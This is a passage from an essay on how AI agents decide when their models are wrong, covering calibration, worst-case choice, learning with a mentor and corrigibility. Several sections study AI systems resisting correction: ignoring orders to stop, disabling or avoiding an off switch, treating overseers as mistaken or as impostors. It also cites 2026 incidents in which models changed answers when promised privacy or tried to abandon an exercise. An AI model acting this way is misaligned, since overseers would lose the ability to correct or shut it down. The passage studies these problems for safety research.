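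If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the agent gives an interval that includes every possible value, so it can't miss, and $\alpha_t$ rises again. If $\alpha_t$ rises above one, the interval is empty, so the agent must miss, and $\alpha_t$ falls. The target $\alpha_t$ therefore can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Its total movement is $\gamma$ times the sum of the gaps between $\alpha$ and $m_t$, so those gaps must nearly cancel. In this example, the miss rate over 1,000 predictions is within 1.9 percentage points of 10%, whatever the data.

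An agent could also achieve 90% coverage by giving an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the intervals are useful. The intervals also widen only after a miss. Suppose $\alpha_t$ is 0.1 when a robot's sensor fails, and each later error is larger than all previous ones. The robot misses three times before its interval becomes infinite, which is too late if the first miss sends it down a staircase.

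### The stated confidence of language models

Language models can state how confident they are, but checking their calibration requires a stable answer to compare with the outcome. A model may not give one. In the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5's answers changed under questioning and depended on whether Anthropic had promised to keep them private.

The incidents are a warning about stated confidence in unfamiliar conditions, but they don't show how well calibrated the model is, partly because the internet was real in all of them. To measure calibration, testers would need to run many exercises, some real and some simulated, and record the model's probability in each before revealing the answer.

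For rare harms, building such a record means letting some of the harms happen. Suppose a model always gives a 1% chance that its target is real, and the true frequency is 5%. A bettor who knew the true frequency would typically need about 73 independent cases to reject the 1% at the 5% significance level, and the target would have been real in three or four of them. Harmless tests avoid this problem, but calibration in tests may not carry over to real use. A model that had seen 1,000 exercises, all of them simulated, would be well calibrated on them if it put the chance of a real target near zero, but it would wrongly give the same near-zero chance to the first real target it encountered.

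## Choosing actions when the model is known to be wrong

An agent may discover that its model is wrong long before it finds a better one, and it usually has to keep acting in the meantime. If it still chooses the actions its model rates highest, it can do worse than if it had done nothing.

### A bet that looks favourable

Suppose in each round a predictor looks at two new yes-or-no questions. It knows both answers and can foresee how the agent would answer each one. It then asks the agent one of the questions. The agent can decline to answer, or it can bet on an answer, gaining 1.1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. The agent correctly thinks yes and no are equally likely for both questions. It also thinks its choice of answer has no effect on which answer is right.

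Whichever question comes up, the agent expects to gain $0.5 \times 1.1 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.05$, so it bets. But it would get both questions right only a quarter of the time. In all other rounds the predictor can ask a question that the agent will get wrong, so the average result is

$$\tfrac14 \times 1.1 - \tfrac34 \times 1 = -0.475$$

The agent wins 25% of its bets instead of 50%, so a well-chosen bet against its model would typically raise an alarm at the 5% level after about 23 rounds. The alarm alone doesn't solve the problem. Any single probability distribution gives at least one of the two answers a probability of 1/2 or more, so the agent will expect to profit from betting as long as it assumes that its choice of answer makes no difference.

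### Planning for the worst case

An agent with a credal set can value each action by its worst expected reward over the distributions $P$ in the set $C$:

$$V(a) = \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[r(a)]$$

It then picks the action with the highest value. In the betting example, the credal set could contain every way in which the predictor might choose its questions. Betting then has a value of −0.475 and declining has a value of 0, so the agent declines. (If it could choose its answers with a coin that the predictor couldn't foresee, it would be right half the time whatever the question, and betting would guarantee an average gain of 0.05. Randomising helps forecasters stay calibrated for the same reason.)

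Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of infra-Bayesianism extends worst-case choice to agents that learn. Updating every distribution in the credal set separately, the obvious way to learn, can make an agent abandon a good plan. Suppose a bag holds one red ball and two others, each of which may be black or yellow. Someone draws a ball, and the agent wins if it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent wins by correctly guessing whether it is red or black. A plan to guess black wins with probability 2/3 whatever is in the bag, while a plan to guess red could win with probability as low as 1/3. But once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, the worst-case chance of winning is 0 for black and 1/3 for red, so it switches to red.

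*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes how infra-Bayesian updating avoids this. For each distribution, the agent records the reward it would have expected in the cases that the observation ruled out. Here it adds back the chance of a yellow ball, so guessing black is still worth 2/3 and guessing red is still worth 1/3.

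### Hypotheses about part of the world

A credal set also lets a hypothesis leave parts of the world unspecified. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that can predict its own movements and those of objects fairly well, but can only put limits on what people might do. In the paper's framework, each hypothesis assigns every action a credal set over outcomes. At each step, the outcome may be drawn from any distribution in that set, and which distribution it is can depend on everything the agent has done so far.

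In the alternating-coin example, "every odd-numbered flip is heads" is a true hypothesis of this kind, even though it doesn't cover the even-numbered flips. An agent that believed this hypothesis could win every bet on an odd-numbered flip and decline the rest.

Let $V^*$ be the best worst-case reward per step that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis. The agent's regret after $T$ steps is

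$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the agent's average reward per step is eventually close to $V^*$ or above it. Kosoy (2024) introduced this setting and proved the first regret bounds in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. Appel and Kosoy extended them to reinforcement learning with finitely many states, where regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, but their method isn't computationally efficient.

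*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient method for a special case. The learner first assumes that the world has very little freedom and picks the action with the best worst case under that assumption. It repeats the action until the average outcome strays too far from what it allowed for, then assumes the world has more freedom and chooses again. Over $T$ steps, it has to choose again only about $\log T$ times. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a regret bound that grows as $T^{2/3}$, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to $\sqrt T$. Over a million steps, this lowers the bound on the average shortfall per step from about 0.01 to 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms.

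The special case applies only when the possible actions and the possible outcomes each fill a ball, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome. Kosoy and Pathak prove that several small generalisations, such as letting outcomes fill a simplex instead of a ball, make the problem NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method for them.

All these bounds assume that at least one hypothesis in the class is true. This is a much weaker form of realizability, because a true hypothesis can be vague. Agnostic learning doesn't need this assumption and guarantees performance nearly as good as that of the best strategy on a fixed list, whatever the environment. But according to Kosoy and Pathak, such guarantees usually require too much data in reinforcement learning.

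### What caution costs

Aryal and colleagues built a simple infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on two levers, one that pays 70% of the time and one that pays 30%. In risky worlds, the better-paying lever also has some chance of costing 1,000. The agent gave no probabilities to "safe" and "risky", and planned for the worse of the two. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents that chose the lever with the higher expected reward:

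| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian agent with the right prior, but it didn't need the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, it almost always used the lever that gave less reward. Because it avoided the other lever, it didn't gather the evidence that could have shown that lever was safe.

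With a larger credal set, the agent may be unable to choose at all. If the set contains every distribution, any action might lead to the worst possible outcome, so all actions have the same worst-case value. *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2016) warns that allowing for too many ways a model could be wrong may leave little of value to say about the decision.

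A smaller set can be arbitrary. In another test by Aryal and colleagues, the first lever gave a reward between 30% and 70% of the time and the second between 40% and 80%, and these chances could change at every step. The agent always chose the second lever, and would have done so even if the first had rewarded it more in every past round. If the designers had set the second lever's lower limit at 29%, the agent would always have chosen the first.

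The set can also exclude the truth. If the second lever pays 20% of the time, the agent's guarantee of 40% does not hold. A betting monitor can test whether the ranges hold, but if they don't, the agent again has a model it knows is wrong.

### A penalty for implausible alternatives

Economists have a method that doesn't need a sharp boundary. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, study decision-makers who treat their models as approximations. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, point out that an agent that considers only the worst of its own models isn't guarding against misspecification, because it still acts as if one of them were right. They derive a more cautious rule from axioms about rational preferences. In its most tractable form, the agent considers every distribution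 $P$, but subtracts less from an action's value for distributions far from its list of models $M$:

$$V(a) = \min_{P}\left\{\mathbb{E}_P[u(a)] + \lambda \min_{Q \in M} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)\right\}$$

Here $u$ is the agent's utility and the KL divergence uses natural logarithms. A small $\lambda$ makes the agent very cautious. If $\lambda$ is infinite, the agent considers only the models on its list, as in ordinary worst-case choice.

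In the betting example, suppose the agent's only model gives it a 50% chance of winning. With $\lambda = 20$, betting has a value of 0.022 and the agent accepts. With $\lambda = 5$, the value is −0.059 and it declines. The decision switches at about $\lambda = 11$. The cautious agent avoids the loss without ever considering a predictor. But the axioms don't determine how cautious it should be.

The formula implies a guarantee that doesn't assume realizability. If the true distribution is $P^*$, the action's real expected utility is at least $V(a)$ minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence of the closest model from $P^*$. The guarantee is useful only when some model is nearly right. For the bet with $\lambda = 20$, it guarantees an expected utility of at least −2.6, which is uninformative because the agent can't lose more than 1.

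The penalty also does not protect against events that every model rules out. Any distribution that gives such an event positive probability has infinite KL divergence from every model, so the agent ignores the event at any $\lambda$. If all of a robot's models give zero probability to a drawer being locked, the robot will never plan for a locked drawer.

### Caution that depends on fit

Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets the data set $\lambda$. Lanzani's agent scores an action separately under each of its models, with the same kind of penalty, and averages the scores using its posterior. After $t$ observations it sets

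$$\lambda_t = \frac{c\,t}{\mathrm{LLR}_t}$$

where $c$ is a constant. $\mathrm{LLR}_t$ is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the best model from a broad class of alternatives fits the data than the agent's own best model does. If the agent's models fit badly, $\lambda$ falls and the agent becomes more cautious.

In one of Lanzani's examples, a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The agent can bet 1 at even odds on heads or tails, or stay out. Its two hypotheses are that heads comes up 90% or 40% of the time. The 40% hypothesis has the smaller KL divergence from the truth, so an ordinary Bayesian ends up betting on tails and loses 0.2 per flip on average. For Lanzani's agent, $\lambda$ settles at about $c/0.081$. If $c$ is below 0.2, that value makes the agent cautious enough to stay out.

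Lanzani proves that for any tolerance there is a value of $c$ that gives two guarantees, up to that tolerance. Even if all its models are wrong, the agent's long-run average payoff is at least what it could guarantee by always taking the action whose worst outcome is best. If one of its models is nearly right, the agent also earns as much on average as the best action would. Rules that make caution respond much more or much less strongly to the log-likelihood ratio fail to provide one of these guarantees in some decision problems.

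So the safety guarantee doesn't need realizability, but it has other conditions. The same model must fit best whatever the agent does, which excludes cases where the agent's actions hide the error. Each outcome can depend only on the current action, and that relationship can't change over time. The alternating coin breaks this condition. The alternatives in the log-likelihood ratio also treat flips as independent, so a fair coin seems to fit perfectly and the agent becomes less cautious.

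The agent may also alternate indefinitely between cautious and bold actions. Its models may predict well while it acts cautiously, so it becomes less concerned that they are wrong and tries something bolder. The models then predict badly, and the agent returns to caution. Lanzani uses such cycles to explain swings in monetary policy. If a bold action could do permanent damage, the agent risks that damage in every cycle.

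### Pessimism and precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine worst-case choice with a mentor who can act in the agent's place. The agent ranks its world models by posterior probability and keeps the top ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case value across these models. To decide whether to defer, it samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its posterior. The mentor acts if its value in the sampled world would exceed the plan's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

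Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that the agent is unlikely to be the first to cause any given event $E$. The proof gives the true world a twin that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then pays no reward ever again. No experience before $E$ can distinguish the two. If $\beta$ is high enough, the twin stays among the models that the agent considers, so causing $E$ has a worst case of zero. The probability that this protection lasts for the agent's whole life is at least

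$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

where $w_E$ is the twin's prior probability. If that is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999999$. The designers don't have to specify which events are bad. But harmless events have twins too, so a very pessimistic agent leaves many harmless firsts to the mentor.

The proofs assume that the agent's class contains the true world and the mentor's policy. The result about precedent may still hold without the true world. Suppose every model in the class has its own twin with a thousandth of its prior probability. Until $E$ happens, the twins together keep about a thousandth of the posterior, whether or not any model is true. With $\beta = 99.95\%$, the agent therefore always considers at least one twin. But the agent might then defer to the mentor forever, and computing the pessimistic plan is generally intractable.

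*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses a similar idea to check another agent's actions. The oracle keeps a posterior over theories of the world. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. The oracle can therefore discard theories whose posteriors are below that level and use the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory. If the true theory had a prior of 10% and $\delta$ is 5%, the oracle must keep every theory with a posterior of at least 0.5%.

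This guarantee depends on realizability. If the true theory is missing, all the remaining theories may predict that a dangerous action is safe. Even if the true theory is included, the oracle can't identify it, so how low to set the cutoff is a guess.

### Asking for help without a world model

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses no prior over worlds. At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who chooses the action. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes that chance. Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving the whole period minus the agent's. This is a demanding standard, because even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per step leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

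The agent can learn from the mentor because of an assumption called local generalisation. If the mentor's policy is $\pi$ and $\mu(x, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x$, then for some constant $L$,

$$|\mu(x, \pi(x)) - \mu(x, \pi(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

An action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the mentor braked for a pedestrian 20 metres away, braking for one at 21 metres is probably safe too.

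Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, the regret and the rate of asking can fall to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where actions have lasting effects. There the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than time.

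The 2024 result therefore assumes realizability about the mentor instead of the world. This assumption is often more likely to hold, since a driver's policy, for example, may be much simpler than the traffic it responds to. But local generalisation can fail if the agent's description of a situation leaves out something important. For example, two mushrooms may look almost the same to a robot cook even though only one is poisonous.

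### When stopping is harmful

Many of these methods fall back on declining, stopping or waiting for a mentor. That works for the bettor, who loses nothing by declining, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash. Waiting for help may not work either, because a human driver might take ten seconds to respond when the car has only one second to act.

Worst-case choice can handle this if the agent treats stopping as an action with its own risks. Suppose the car's credal set puts the chance of a crash at 5–20% if it stops in its lane, 1–10% if it slows down and pulls over, and 0.1–30% if it carries on. The car should pull over, because that action has the lowest maximum chance of a crash. Lanzani's safety guarantee doesn't help here, because the worst outcome of all three actions is a crash.

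After an alarm, the agent also has less reason to trust these estimates. Designers can reduce the problem by choosing a fallback in advance, such as pulling over, and testing it under many conditions, including ones where the main model fails. An agent can also ask for help before it starts something that is dangerous to interrupt. A surgical robot, for example, can safely hand over to a surgeon before the first incision, but perhaps not halfway through an operation.

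The fallback also has to be available, which it wasn't when Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise in one of the 2026 incidents.

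## Accepting correction when the model of the overseer is wrong

When an agent's model is wrong, a human overseer may notice first and order the agent to stop. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets its overseers correct it, change it or shut it down. One proposal for making agents corrigible is to leave them unsure what people want, so that they treat an order to stop as evidence about what is good. This can work if the agent's hypotheses about people include the truth, but otherwise the agent may decide that the overseer is mistaken.

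### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action whose value to a human, $U$, it doesn't know. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks $U$ is 10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the human knows $U$ and stops only bad actions, waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. In general, waiting beats the best alternative by

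$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}$$

which is 4 here. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The argument assumes that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. The robot must also be unsure whether the action is good, because a robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting and loses something if the human might stop it by mistake. The human's decision must depend on $U$, because if lightning pressed the switch at random, the robot would have no reason to leave the switch working.

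Finally, the human must not make the wrong choice too often. If the human does so with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6 - 10e$, which is better than acting only if $e$ is below 40%. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that leans towards acting will wait only if it thinks the probability that the action is bad is higher than the probability that the human chooses wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

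Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates the requirements as calibrated uncertainty about the objective and a correct model of the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model of the human to future work.

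### Three orders to stop

Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that an action is good, and believes that its overseer makes the wrong call 5% of the time. It wouldn't ask for permission, since 0.1% is less than 5%, but the overseer tells it to stop anyway. An order to stop is 19 times as probable if the action is bad as if it is good. After $n$ independent orders, the odds that the action is good are

$$999 \times \left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^{n}$$

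After one order to stop, the agent is still 98% sure that the action is good. After two it is 73% sure, and after three only 13% sure, so it stops. If the possible harm is ten times the possible benefit, the agent should stop after the second order. These figures hold only if the orders are independent, for example if they come from three people who have each looked at the plan separately. One person pressing the same button three times counts as little more than one order.

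Now suppose that "the action is bad" is not in the agent's hypothesis space. Every hypothesis about the action assigns the same probability, 5%, to an order to stop, so no number of orders can make the agent doubt the action. It can only change its mind about the overseer. If it starts with a 1% suspicion that the overseer answers at random, this rises to 9% after one order, 50% after two and 91% after three.

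The damage can spread to other decisions. Although the overseer was right all three times, the agent has learned to largely ignore its orders. Before the three orders, an order to stop a different action that the agent does think could be bad would have shifted the agent's odds that the action is bad by a factor of about 17, but afterwards it shifts them by a factor of only 1.2.

If the overseer errs 5% of the time, the probability of three mistaken orders in a row is 1 in 8,000. Such a run is strong evidence that something in the agent's model is wrong, but an agent applying Bayes' rule can only treat it as evidence against the overseer.

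### A sign error in the reward function

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, builds games in which a programming mistake has this effect. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) An AI system chooses between a safe option worth 1 to the human and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In 10% of systems, a sign error turns the −50 into +54.

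A faulty system is still uncertain about the human's preferences, but it ignores the human's orders because it would prefer the risky option whether that option were worth 2 or 54. In 5% of games, the system is faulty and the risky option is actually worth −50. These games contribute −2.5 to the average result, and no game can have a result above 2, so the human loses on average whatever orders they give.

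Carey then adds a shutdown option and tries several ways to make the faulty system use it:

| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| The system decides whether to obey | A faulty system ignores the order |
| Designers hard-code shutdown | A faulty system obeys, unless it can avoid the situation in which the order would reach it |
| The system gets a large reward for shutting down | Correct systems shut down too, so they achieve nothing |
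| The system gets as much for shutting down as it would expect from continuing | A faulty system avoids the button if this brings even a tiny benefit |

Hard-coded shutdown works well if the system can't get around it. The human orders the safe option and then a shutdown, which earns 1 from each correct system and loses nothing from the faulty ones. But this design is fragile because a system might, for example, find another use for the button's hardware.

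Carey's sign error is an extreme case, but a wrong prior can have the same effect. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, rather than on every part of the system being correct. The system should also have a slight incentive to keep the module.

### When obedience pays

Always obeying also has drawbacks. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step, uses the orders to estimate what the human wants, and decides whether to obey. The paper proves that if the human sometimes errs and the robot's model is correct, the best robot sometimes disobeys and does better than one that always obeys.

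A wrong model can reverse this. In their simulations, each action had ten features that the human might care about. A robot whose model lacked some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. Designers who are unsure what matters to people should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

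Milli and colleagues also give the robot a way to detect features missing from its model. Suppose three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the two features in the model. No weighting of these features makes the middle action the single best one, so an order to take it suggests that the human cares about something else or has made a mistake. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether preferences estimated from that order alone would have led it to the same action. If too many orders fail this check, it obeys all later orders. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

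Carey points out that the test relies on the rest of the robot's world model. Suppose the robot can't distinguish two actions, a good one and a bad one, and always performs the bad one. During the test, the human's orders all look like the same action to the robot, so it predicts them perfectly and passes. It then starts choosing for itself and performs the bad action forever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would never shut down.

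### What the overseer can't see

Even if every part of the agent's model is correct, it may have good reason not to wait. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that writes code to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is in an old or a new format. All four combinations are equally likely:

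| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The assistant then bypasses the user half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

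Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less, even though the assistant can always defer without loss to a user who knows everything it knows. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can also reduce deference. Wrong models are therefore harder to spot, because an assistant that fails to ask doesn't necessarily have one.

### Fully updated deference

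In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about $U$ only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the earlier example, waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time is worth 5.5. If the robot could disable the switch and study people until it knew $U$, doing so would be worth 6.

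Researchers at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that considers only hypotheses in which people want the universe filled with paperclips, and is unsure only about the colour. When people try to shut it down, it could learn something about their wishes by letting them, but it can instead learn their favourite colour in other ways and then make the paperclips.

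Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, replies in the article that an AI could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given every better hypothesis a probability of zero. He adds that continuing to observe is itself an action, so the AI should ask permission for that too unless it is guaranteed to be harmless. He also says that if the AI's final estimate were slightly wrong but still gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably be far better off than without the AI.

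Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI answers that an AI stops learning when further evidence isn't worth gathering, which may be long before it is certain. It can foresee reaching that point and protect itself from shutdown now. He expects any learning rule that people currently know how to state to end up far from human values. Even a perfect rule would only make correction unnecessary and wouldn't make the AI accept it.

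According to the article, the dispute is about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. This is a question of realizability, meaning whether the AI's hypotheses include the true one. Russell's first reply assumes that designers can ensure they do, which an embedded agent can't count on. His 99.9% figure depends on the error having small consequences, but in Carey's game a single wrong sign is enough to cause a large loss. Yudkowsky asserts that every known rule would go badly wrong but doesn't prove it here. But he seems right on the narrower point that an agent that defers only to gain information has no reason to defer once it expects to learn nothing more.

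### Corrections that no hypothesis explains

An agent might take repeated disagreement with its overseer as a sign that its own hypotheses are incomplete. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built this idea into a robot arm. The robot assumes that a person who guides its movement is trying, imperfectly, to minimise some cost $C_\theta$:

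$$P(\text{movement} \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta\, C_\theta(\text{movement})}$$

The robot estimates the weights $\theta$, which describe what the person cares about, and $\beta$, which describes how closely the person's movements fit those weights. If $\beta$ is low for every $\theta$, no weights fit the person's movements well, so the robot's list of what people care about is probably incomplete.

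Twelve people guided the robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered only efficiency, the distance to the table and the distance to the laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no way to represent, it had low confidence in every hypothesis.

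However, when people started from a different position, some of the movements that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop. The robot confidently inferred from these movements that the laptop was what mattered. Other people's movements passed close to the laptop, so combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence.

Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to correct the arm by pushing it as it moved. Half the tasks involved a feature the robot knew about, such as height above the table, and the other half involved a feature missing from its model. A standard robot learned from every push as if one of its hypotheses explained it. The new robot learned less from pushes it couldn't explain. When the relevant feature was missing, the new robot ended up significantly closer to the movement people wanted ($p = 0.001$), mainly because it avoided learning the wrong things. When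 the feature was present, there was no significant difference. People also reported less unwanted learning with the new robot, but didn't feel that it understood the task better.

A low $\beta$ can also mean that the robot has the wrong model of how people make mistakes, and the method can't distinguish between these explanations. The agent that received three orders to stop had the same problem and blamed the overseer. A rich hypothesis space makes detection even harder, because some hypothesis will nearly always fit a single correction.

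Bobu and colleagues suggest that when the alarm goes off, the robot could ask for clarification or, in some settings, dismiss the correction and carry on. Dismissing a confusing push may be sensible when a robot is learning how high to hold a cup. But dismissing an order to stop would be the worst response, because the orders that the agent can't explain are the ones most likely to concern something missing from its model. The agent should obey such an order and then investigate.

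### Deference that doesn't depend on beliefs

Designers can also try to make the agent defer to people regardless of what it believes about them. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues required such an agent to shut down when asked, leave its shutdown button alone, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise do its job well. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result of that work was a robot that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

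Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate goals in order of priority: wait for the human's decision, keep the switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. Each has a weight, from $\alpha_1$ for waiting down to $\alpha_5$ for the task. Waiting scores $+1$, and acting without permission scores $-1$. If the task's value always lies between $-B$ and $B$, the weights must satisfy

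$$2\alpha_1 > 2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5$$

The left side is what the agent loses by not waiting, and the right side is an upper limit on what it could gain from the lower goals by acting at once. The agent therefore waits even if it is certain the action is good, and even if its hypothesis space doesn't include the possibility that the action is bad.

This removes the dependence on beliefs about what people want, but the agent still relies on its beliefs about the world to predict whether an action would damage the switch or have irreversible effects. If it doesn't know that a certain cable powers the switch, it could cut the cable while believing it was following its rules.

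Nayebi also gives a guarantee for many rounds when the agent has learned its goals imperfectly, but its conditions are very restrictive. They can all hold only if the agent values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. The upper bound on the chance of failure also multiplies the errors by a factor that passes 400 million by the tenth round. The real chance of failure could be much lower, but the theorem doesn't show this.

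Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, modifies the agent's goal instead. The agent scores each action by the reward it would predict if it could block all changes to its goals without any penalty. It then picks the action with the highest score, without considering later scores. Since the score already assumes that the agent can block changes, it gains nothing by actually blocking one. Hudson reports that the method worked in simple grid worlds and in language models prompted to use it, and says that it needn't reduce performance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), however, argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. It also argues that the case for expecting dangerous resistance to shutdown needs more evidence, so the loss in performance may not always be justified.

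Anthropic relies on training for its Claude models. *Claude's new constitution*, which it published in January 2026, generally prioritizes not undermining appropriate human oversight over the model's other values during the current phase of AI development, on the grounds that a model may be mistaken or have flawed values. This reasoning suits an agent with missing hypotheses, because the agent can accept correction without seeing what is wrong with its action, as long as it accepts that it might be missing something. But training doesn't guarantee that the priority will hold throughout a long task, and in the 2026 incidents the effect of reminders about scope faded within a few turns.

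### Who should run the detector

An agent has to use parts of its own model to look for errors in that model. Carey's robot passed its test because it couldn't distinguish the two actions. An agent may also have a reason to suppress a warning that its model is wrong, if the warning would make it give up a plan it thinks is good.

Overseers can run a betting monitor themselves. Before each proposal, the agent states the probability that they will stop the proposal. Suppose the agent always gives a probability of 5%, and the overseers multiply the bettor's wealth by 4 whenever they stop a proposal and by 0.84 whenever they don't. If they stop 20% of proposals, an alarm with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% typically sounds after about 21 proposals.

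The agent could avoid this alarm by predicting the orders correctly while still believing that they are mistakes. The agent in the earlier example, after being told to stop three times, expects more such orders and thinks the overseer is guessing. The overseers therefore also need to ask the agent how often it thinks they are wrong, and compare its answer with an independent review of their past decisions. If the agent's estimate is 50% and the review's is 5%, the agent probably has a wrong model of its overseers, perhaps because it lacks a hypothesis that would explain their orders. Bobu and colleagues' robot couldn't make this comparison, because it had only the corrections.

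Reviewers can share the overseers' blind spots and may not know facts that the agent knows, as in the file-deletion example, so the agent should also report its own doubts. An alarm from either the reviewers or the agent should be enough to make the agent more cautious, and only the overseers should be able to clear it.

### When new hypotheses change what counts as correction

The obvious remedy after an alarm is to give the agent more hypotheses. Adding "the action is bad" would make it responsive to orders again, but adding other hypotheses could make it less responsive. Suppose the agent that was 99.9% sure the action was good, and gave way after three orders to stop, adds the hypothesis that an impostor is sending the orders and would certainly tell it to stop. If it gives this hypothesis a prior probability of 1% and updates on all three orders, it becomes 91% sure that there is an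 impostor and 92% sure that the action is good, instead of 13%.

Impostors do exist, so the agent needs to be able to suspect one, but designers can prevent that suspicion from affecting whether it obeys. The agent might use all its hypotheses to predict what will happen, while a separate mechanism, such as Carey's small verified module, determines what counts as an order to stop. The agent could report that it suspects an impostor, but only after stopping. An impostor could also stop the agent, but that is usually a smaller risk than letting the agent decide for itself which orders are real. Where stopping is dangerous, the order should trigger a fallback that the designers have already tested.

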